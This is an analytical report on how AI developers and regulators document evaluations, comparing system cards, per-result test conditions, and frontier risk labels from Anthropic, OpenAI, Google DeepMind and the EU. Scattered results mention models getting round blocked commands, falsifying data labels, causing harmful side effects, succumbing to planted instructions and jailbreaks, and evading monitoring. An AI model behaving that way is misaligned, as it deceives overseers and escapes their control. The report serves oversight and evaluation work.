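OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. Astra stayed within its authorised scope more often than Sol in the test on its launch page, and received fewer flags in the simulated coding tasks. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tasks were different. OpenAI revised its system card on 9 September to clarify that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol is therefore too broad unless it specifies the tasks.

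### Test conditions in the EU code of practice

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models recognises that a model's risk depends on what surrounds it. Its safety and security chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the model, but also to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the systems and other software it may be built into and the computing power it will have in use.

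Evaluators should test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools, and should try to match the skill of the people who might misuse it. They have to account for planned integrations, and for known integrations of similar models if the provider can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way. The chapter also lists the number of users among the factors that can contribute to systemic risk.

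Tarn's developer would therefore have to test Tarn-1 with a terminal and a loop if it planned to sell the coding agent, even though the duty concerns the model. It couldn't avoid this testing by leaving the agent to another company, because other developers' models already run in similar agents. If it later let the agent make payments, the expected use would change, and the earlier evaluation might no longer match that use.

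The rule makes a model test more useful to people who care about the product, but it leaves the provider a lot of discretion. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree about what it is. Two providers could both follow the code but use different scaffolds and make different guesses about their users, so their results would not be directly comparable.

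## Recording the unit in model cards and system cards

People who want to apply a test result to another configuration usually start with a model card or system card, the document a developer publishes with a release. They need to know which configuration the developer tested. Cards often make this difficult to find out, partly because the format dates from a time when a typical model did one job.

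### From one model to a system

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper recommends that developers break down results by demographic group, such as age, and by conditions, such as lighting, because a good average can hide a high error rate for older men.

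One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards describes a network that detects smiles in photos. The card lists finding smiling photos in an album as an intended use and rules out judging emotions. All its error rates apply at a decision threshold of 0.5. The card is a nearly complete record of the unit because it covers one network with one kind of input, one setting and a short list of uses. The other sample card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so Mitchell and colleagues want developers to update the card with each release.

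The model card format depends on developers being able to list a model's uses. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define these uses as broadly as they like, so the entry for a general-purpose model gives almost no information. OpenAI's 2020 model card for GPT-3 named developers working through its API as the main direct users, and those developers could largely choose what to build. Without a definite use, it is hard to choose realistic test conditions.

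No single model determines what appears in an Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) argues that documents about individual models may not explain a system in which several models send signals to each other. It proposes "system cards" that give an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data. Meta (2022) used Instagram's feed ranking as its first example, and acknowledged that one card may not suit every reader because the company keeps testing new features on its users. By June 2023, Meta had 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2023).

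OpenAI adopted the term "system card" for GPT-4 in March 2023, mainly so that the document could cover safeguards. The GPT-4 card often uses the system as its unit of analysis in order to include usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Meta's system cards help users understand why they see a post, while OpenAI's describe what could go wrong with a model and what the company does about it. Most system cards that AI developers publish do not include a diagram of components.

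### Titles and contents

Anthropic called its March 2024 report on Claude 3 a "model card" and its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "system card", although both mostly report tests of Claude models. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro lists product-level filtering among its safety measures, but developers who use the model through an API may not get that filtering. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent covers a product with a browser, a terminal and connections to users' other accounts.

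Other companies choose different units. Red Hat wrote a system card for a single chatbot that serves its subscribers. AWS (2022) publishes "AI Service Cards" for cloud services such as face matching. Some of Meta's *System cards* now describe a whole category, such as "AI systems that generate text", without naming a model in the title.

One card can also cover several units. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes their successors as "two configurations" of one model, with different levels of safeguards. On its launch page for the June models, Anthropic reports an alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and infers that Fable 5's alignment will be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but not for how often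 a Fable user gets help with a cyberattack, because the extra safeguards are meant to change that.

Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also changed the reported effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max" to "high". In addition, it changed how some safeguards work and rewrote their descriptions throughout the card. Anyone who saved the first version may therefore attribute some of Fable's results to Mythos, or rely on an outdated description of a safeguard.

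OpenAI expanded its card for GPT-6 Astra after publication, though the title still names only Astra. On 22 September the company added an appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another on "dots", a product made of always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Ten results from the GPT-6 cards

The main text on Astra and the appendix on Sol and Luna are in effect two cards, because each reports its own results and safeguards. The table lists five results from each. "Not stated" means that OpenAI does not give that detail, either with the result or in the test description that the appendix refers to.

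| Result | Checkpoint | Safeguards | Tools and harness | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Astra:** planted instructions succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts | "Safeguards-enabled" | On, but not listed | Coding, tool use and computer use; harness not stated | 1,810 attacks selected by the testing company Gray Swan |
| **Astra:** harmful side effects in 3.4% of office tasks, or 3.0% with a confirmation policy | Not stated | Confirmation policy off, then on; others not stated | Browser, email, messaging and sales software | Deliberately ambiguous tasks |
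| **Astra:** working browser exploit after 29 hours, adapted to the official release in 12 more | Not stated | Not stated | Codex harness, web access, up to 64 subagents | Real software in a laboratory |
| **Astra:** 34 severe flags in 54,218 coding tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Codex harness, with another model simulating the tools | Last turn of reconstructed staff tasks |
| **Astra:** false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | "Near-final" | Not stated | Not stated | Simulated research task from the evaluator Apollo Research |
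| **Sol and Luna:** refuse 81.3% and 73.0% of severe biological jailbreaks | Not stated | Production safeguards off | Not stated | Fixed prompts designed to defeat earlier models |
| **Sol and Luna:** no attacks on a planted target | Not stated | Production cyber safeguards off | Not stated | Very hard hacking exercises at maximum effort |
| **Sol:** 42 severe flags in 50,319 coding tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Codex harness, with another model simulating the tools | Last turn of reconstructed staff tasks |
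| **Sol and Luna:** 53.2 and 54.5 on HealthBench, a test of health answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Default verbosity, with scores adjusted for length |
| **Sol and Luna:** 79.2% and 69.2% on practical laboratory knowledge | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions |

The biggest gap is the checkpoint, which OpenAI describes in only two of the ten rows. Both are for tests by outsiders, and neither description identifies a particular version. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

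OpenAI is clearer about the confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent should ask the user before acting. Without the policy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful side effects in 18.8% of the office tasks and Astra in 3.4%, a ratio of about 5.5. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a ratio of about 2.7. The first ratio is more informative about the models, and the second about what customers would notice. OpenAI labels the condition without the policy "Base Model", which may confuse readers who use that term for a network before fine-tuning.

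Refusals complicate the laboratory test. Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%, but its score rises to 90.00% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The lower score measures Astra with its refusal training, and the higher one is a cautious estimate of how it might score without that training. For GPT-6 Sol, the appendix gives a single score of 79.2% and doesn't specify how OpenAI counted refusals. If they counted as failures, a single refusal would raise the cautious estimate above 80%, since each of the 60 questions is worth 1.7 percentage points.

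Results can also differ between documents. OpenAI's summary of AISI's test of supply-chain attacks gives 60 cases in 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention internet access. AISI's own report, published later in September, gives 29.2% for complete attacks. The figures may come from different checkpoints, run lengths or versions of the test, but OpenAI's summary doesn't contain enough detail to tell. Results differ even within OpenAI's card. The main text reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tries to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs, while the appendix, which uses an updated test, reports 7.3%. A quotation from a card should therefore include the section and the version's date.

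The card does record some differences between deployments well. Under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits, which show that a security flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI also explains that it doesn't monitor Astra for misaligned actions in the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the Responses API, OpenAI monitors some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation. A company that builds on Astra needs to know which API it is using before it counts this monitoring as a safeguard.

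### Documents the law requires

The EU and California require some of this information, but they mostly organise it by model.

| Document | Main reader | Details that help identify the unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation, Annex XI of the AI Act | EU and national authorities, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, and the kinds of system the model can go into |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Annex XII | Those companies | How the model interacts with hardware or software outside it, and the maximum input size |
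| Model Report, EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Versions on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ |
| Transparency report, California's SB 53 | The public | Release date, intended uses and restrictions on use |

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires evaluation results and methods, details of adversarial testing and, where applicable, a description of how the software components fit together. That description covers more than the weights and could include filters and routers. Annex XII is more useful to a hospital's software supplier, because it requires documentation of what the surrounding system must provide for the model to work.

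Of the four, the Model Report comes closest to recording the unit beside each result. Developers that sign the code must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities in each evaluation and how scores compare across model versions and test settings. But the report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, which signatories must publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

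SB 53 also requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law doesn't require them to say which checkpoint was tested or which safeguards were active for each result, so every row of the table of GPT-6 results could appear unchanged in a lawful report.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Annex XI requires providers to document all of these but not to publish them, so a regulator may be able to identify a model much more precisely than a customer can.

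### How complete the cards are

Recent surveys suggest that public documentation is incomplete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, covered 30 agents and found agent-specific system cards for only four. For the other 26, readers may have to rely on the underlying model's card, which might not cover the agent's tools and permissions.

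Both surveys assess disclosure by a company or for a product as a whole. A developer could do well in either and still publish a table that mixes scores from a near-final checkpoint with filters on with scores from the released checkpoint with filters off.

Even a complete card can be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading reports of results. They also recommended outside audits. An auditor can check a claim much more easily if the card specifies what to test.

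### A template for each result

A single description of test conditions at the start of a card isn't enough, because the conditions change from one test to the next. A developer can instead attach the same short list of fields to every result. Here are two completed examples for Tarn-1:

| Field | First result | Second result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | 1 in 5 ransomware requests succeeded | 1 in 10,000 ransomware requests succeeded |
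| Unit | Model, through the research endpoint | System: chat app, release 4.2 |
| Checkpoint | tarn-1-2026-08-20, same as released | tarn-1-2026-08-20, same as released |
| Safeguards | Refusal training only | Refusal training and filter set 5 |
| Tools and harness | None | Web search |
| Prompt and settings | No system prompt, temperature 1 | System prompt 12, app defaults |
| Setting and date | Testers posing as attackers, September 2026 | Testers posing as attackers, September 2026 |
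| How refusals count | As failed requests | As failed requests |
| Not tested | Retrained weights, coding agent | Coding agent, accounts with filters off |

If the developer doesn't know what belongs in a field, it should write "unknown", since readers may take a missing field to mean nothing unusual applied. When the developer replaces filter set 5, it should mark the second result as out of date and add a new one after testing. It should keep the old entry so readers can still check claims that relied on it.

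## Reading a frontier risk label

Even a developer that fills in every field for every result often sums up a release in a single label, such as "Critical" or "ASL-3", and many readers see only the label. Some labels describe a model, some a set of safeguards and some a company's whole way of working, so they are not grades on one scale, although they look like it. To interpret a label, a reader needs to know what it applies to, what the test conditions were, who decided on the label and what would change it.

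### Anthropic's ASL and CB levels

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic introduced the levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, basing them on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. At first, a level described a model. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, while an ASL-3 model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. The policy also set out the precautions each level required.

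In October 2024 Anthropic separated capabilities from precautions, using "capability thresholds" for what a model could do and "ASL" for a set of safeguards covering the model's release and the security of its weights. The older usage survived. For example, *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model "remains at ASL-3". Under the revised policy this means that Anthropic kept the same protections, although it sounds like a finding about the model.

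In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. The ASL-3 label therefore described the safeguards applied to Opus 4, not a confirmed capability of its weights.

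Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its Risk Reports now cover all its models together, and a system card explains how one new model changes the latest report. The 2026 cards use separate labels for chemical and biological capabilities, while "ASL-3" is still used for protections. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. A CB-2 model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

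Anthropic decides on these labels itself. According to its June 2026 card, its subject experts write up their findings and collect internal feedback, and then its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a similar process for an earlier release, in which the chief executive made the final decision.

Anthropic can also change what a label means. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that version 3.3 of the policy redefined the threshold for novel weapons. A model used to cross it by significantly helping threat actors, but now has to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". thezvi calls this a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. The change may already have affected a result. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could "significantly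 uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to the old definition.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that detect risky biology and cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. In the June card, Anthropic says it treats Mythos 5 as CB-1 and applies ASL-3 protections to Fable 5.

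The CB-1 label applies to the weights, so it also applies to Fable 5, even though a Fable user is much less likely to get the dangerous help. The ASL-3 label is harder to assign to a single unit because it covers two kinds of protection. Its security controls protect the stored weights, which both products share, while its blocking classifiers are part of the system around Fable 5.

The tests fit this reading. For CB-1, Anthropic mostly tested an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It didn't directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. On a virology test that included images, the model scored 0.56, and experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks it scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic says it would have classified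 the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, so the label partly means that Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out.

The evidence on CB-2 was closer. In one exercise, six PhD biologists each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on a strategy against a crop disease. Three of the six teams included a plant pathology specialist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

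Six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters. If all six were equally good, the three generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5), and they could still do so by luck if specialists had a modest advantage. All six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic decided that the model did not reach CB-2, mainly because it had few genuinely new ideas and tended to go along with flawed plans, but it calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Each team in the exercise had a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, so the exercise tested more than the weights. Anthropic expects that better harnesses and prompts could reduce some other weaknesses, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. The same weights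 could therefore come closer to CB-2 without further training.

The two product names don't fully specify the safeguards either. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the Messages API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. Two companies that both use Fable 5 could therefore get different results from the same blocked request.

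In its September card on the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and no safeguards in another. The same weights also run in Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers, so one CB-1 model has at least three deployments.

Models with the same CB label can have different safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 much as it had treated Mythos 5 on these thresholds, but gave it lighter biology classifiers than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi asks why Fable needs the stricter classifiers if Opus 5 does not. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which was also labeled CB-1 but not CB-2, with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.

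### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework labels a capability High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A High capability requires safeguards before release. A Critical one also requires them during development, because a model this capable could do damage while only the developer has access to it.

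These labels rate a model's capability, but their definitions assume components beyond the model's weights. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can be Critical if, with tools, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI therefore has to test a system that combines the model with a harness and tools before it can label the model.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to take precautions. As with Opus 4, the label reflected a risk the developer couldn't rule out. OpenAI also applied this label to a specific product at launch. That product had a browser and a terminal, which another product built on the same model might lack.

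"High" and "treated as High" usually lead to the same safeguards, so the difference matters little when checking whether those safeguards are in place. But it matters a lot when comparing two companies' models, because a developer with weak tests can rule out less and may have to apply more precautionary labels to models that are no more dangerous.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, which is consistent with the label because the same model completes most exploit requests from verified defenders with Daybreak Blue access.

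A company that uses the public version of Astra for customer service learns little from the "Critical" label about what its customers will see. OpenAI's security team can conclude from the label that the weights are worth stealing, and that the weights, training runs and staff access all need safeguards at every stage of release.

Under the April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. New capability results or a revised definition could change Astra's label. A better filter could make a deployment safer, but it wouldn't lower the underlying capability below Critical.

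### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" (CCLs), at which a model or system could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The framework sets these levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other risks. Like OpenAI's labels, a CCL describes what could happen without safeguards.

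Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold in early-warning tests may be close to the CCL, or may reach it before the next round of tests. Google then has time to prepare a response and test more thoroughly. "Reached the alert threshold" is therefore a weaker statement than "reached the CCL", and news reports can easily confuse the two.

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold for the first cyber critical capability level (CCL) but not the level itself. The finding applies to that model with the tools and prompts Google used, and Google has since released newer Gemini models. Google's own governance bodies decide how to respond. The finding could change with a later checkpoint, a better harness, or evidence that a test was too easy.

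### The EU's "systemic risk"

Under the AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal classification for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that it applies to any such model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, whether or not anyone has tested what the model can do. To rebut the presumption, a provider must give evidence of the model's capabilities, and the European Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture and expected tool use.

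Paragraph 40 of the Commission's guidelines covers the case where a provider accepts that its model is highly capable but argues that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission does not consider existing or planned safeguards suitable grounds for exempting the model. It considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The same safeguards can count towards meeting that duty.

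Fable 5's classifiers could therefore help Anthropic comply with the Act, but they couldn't remove a systemic-risk classification. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would also share that classification because they come from the same pre-training run. An EU customer can't tell from the classification which model they are getting.

The Commission decides whether to accept a provider's arguments, and must let the provider see its file and respond before rejecting them. Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model loses the classification, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

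The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only for new reasons. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Wide deployment can therefore help a model qualify for the label, though safeguards in the deployment can't remove it.

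### Verdicts on overall risk

In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic labels the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" and refers to its August Risk Report for the reasoning. The label covers harm that could follow if Anthropic's models pursued goals the company did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this argument from eight claims. Some are mainly about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Another is that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes internal monitoring, isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and the security of the weights. The report also assesses use inside the company separately from use by customers.

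A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how much the verdict can depend on these measures. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts a catastrophic action in a given year, a 10% chance that it has the skill to succeed, and a 20% chance that monitoring misses the attempt. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. If the company switched the monitoring off, the chance would rise fivefold to 0.1%, even though the model's weights would be the same.

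Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly connects the model's risk to how it is used. It lists the model's heavy use inside the company, along with monitoring and security controls, before concluding that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Another company that gave the same model more permissions and monitored it less could not adopt that conclusion.

New information can also change a risk label. Anthropic's June card assessed alignment risk as "very low", although its summary said "low" until a correction on 25 June. By September, Anthropic had raised the assessment to "low" because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous than Mythos 5.

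The change also affects verdicts that depend on earlier ones. In July Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In May it had relied on the finding that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable earlier model. Such comparisons can avoid unnecessary testing, but if the company revises its view of the earlier model, readers also have to reconsider the later one. The newer model may also be cheaper and run in many more places, so similar capability doesn't guarantee similar overall risk.

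According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests thousands of simulated scenarios. The overall risk verdict still stayed at "low", which makes sense because an audit of the model can't by itself show that internal monitoring works or that the incidents won't recur.

The verdict on misalignment shouldn't reassure anyone about misuse either, because it is mainly about the model's own behaviour, and a model can follow a criminal's instructions without pursuing any goal of its own. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the additional production safeguards.

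METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the company's review. They could check whether the report's argument made sense, but checking whether the monitoring worked as described would require more access.

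### The labels side by side

| Label | What it attaches to | Test conditions | Who decides | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL, 2023 policy | Model | Capability tests | Anthropic | New capability results |
| ASL-3, since October 2024 | Set of safeguards | May apply before tests settle what the model can do | Anthropic | Replacing or removing the protections |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | Weights, judged with tools and skilled users | Mostly with refusal training or blocking filters removed | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | New evidence, a better harness or a new definition |
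| "High" | Model's capability, sometimes applied to a launch | Capability tests, or failure to rule the capability out | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | New evidence or a new definition |
| "Critical" in cybersecurity | Capability of a model with tools | Difficult cyber tasks with tools | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | New evidence or a new definition, but not an added filter |
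| Critical capability level | Capability of a model or system without mitigations | Early-warning tests, then closer study | Google's governance bodies | A new checkpoint, harness or test |
| "Systemic risk" | General-purpose model, including its provider's later versions | None for the compute presumption; capability evidence to rebut it | The AI Act by presumption, then the European Commission | An accepted rebuttal or reassessment, but not mitigations |
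| Misalignment risk "low" | Anthropic's models as the company and its customers use them | Audits, incident reports and evidence about monitoring | Anthropic | New incidents, different use or weaker monitoring |

### Whether to label the model or the deployment

The case for labelling the model is that its capabilities go wherever the weights go. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Fable 5 has the same weights, so a label that gave it credit for its classifiers would not reflect the risk from a stolen copy. A developer can also label a model before there is any product, when it has to decide how to protect the weights and who may use them.

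The best objection to labelling a model is that nobody can test weights without running them in some configuration. The "Critical" label depends on the tools OpenAI used, and the CB-2 finding depends partly on how well people worked with Mythos 5. A model label is a judgement about the most capable configuration that testers tried or could reasonably foresee, so it can become outdated when someone builds a better harness. This is a reason to date the label and describe the configuration, but not to replace it with a label for the public chat app, which wouldn't cover the harm a thief could do with stolen weights.

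Labelling the deployment has the advantage of describing what people use. It would distinguish a version of Astra that completes 2.4% of exploit requests from one that completes 92%. Developers would also get credit for better safeguards, whereas a model label stays the same however good the filters are. A hospital choosing an assistant has more use for a label that covers its own settings, users and monitoring.

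Legal duties that depend on the label can become circular. Suppose the law required filters only for high-risk deployments. A developer could add a filter, get a low-risk label because of it, and then no longer have a duty to keep it. The law could fix this by requiring the developer to maintain every safeguard the label was based on, but regulators would then have to check each deployment and each change to it. Paragraph 40 avoids this circularity by leaving the model's classification in place and counting the filter as compliance.

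The model label therefore seems better for duties such as securing weights and testing for dangerous capabilities. The deployment's label matters more when deciding whether to use a product, provided it names the safeguards it relies on. A company buying Fable 5 could record in its contract that the weights are CB-1, list the classifiers and fallback it expects, and ask Anthropic to report changes to either.
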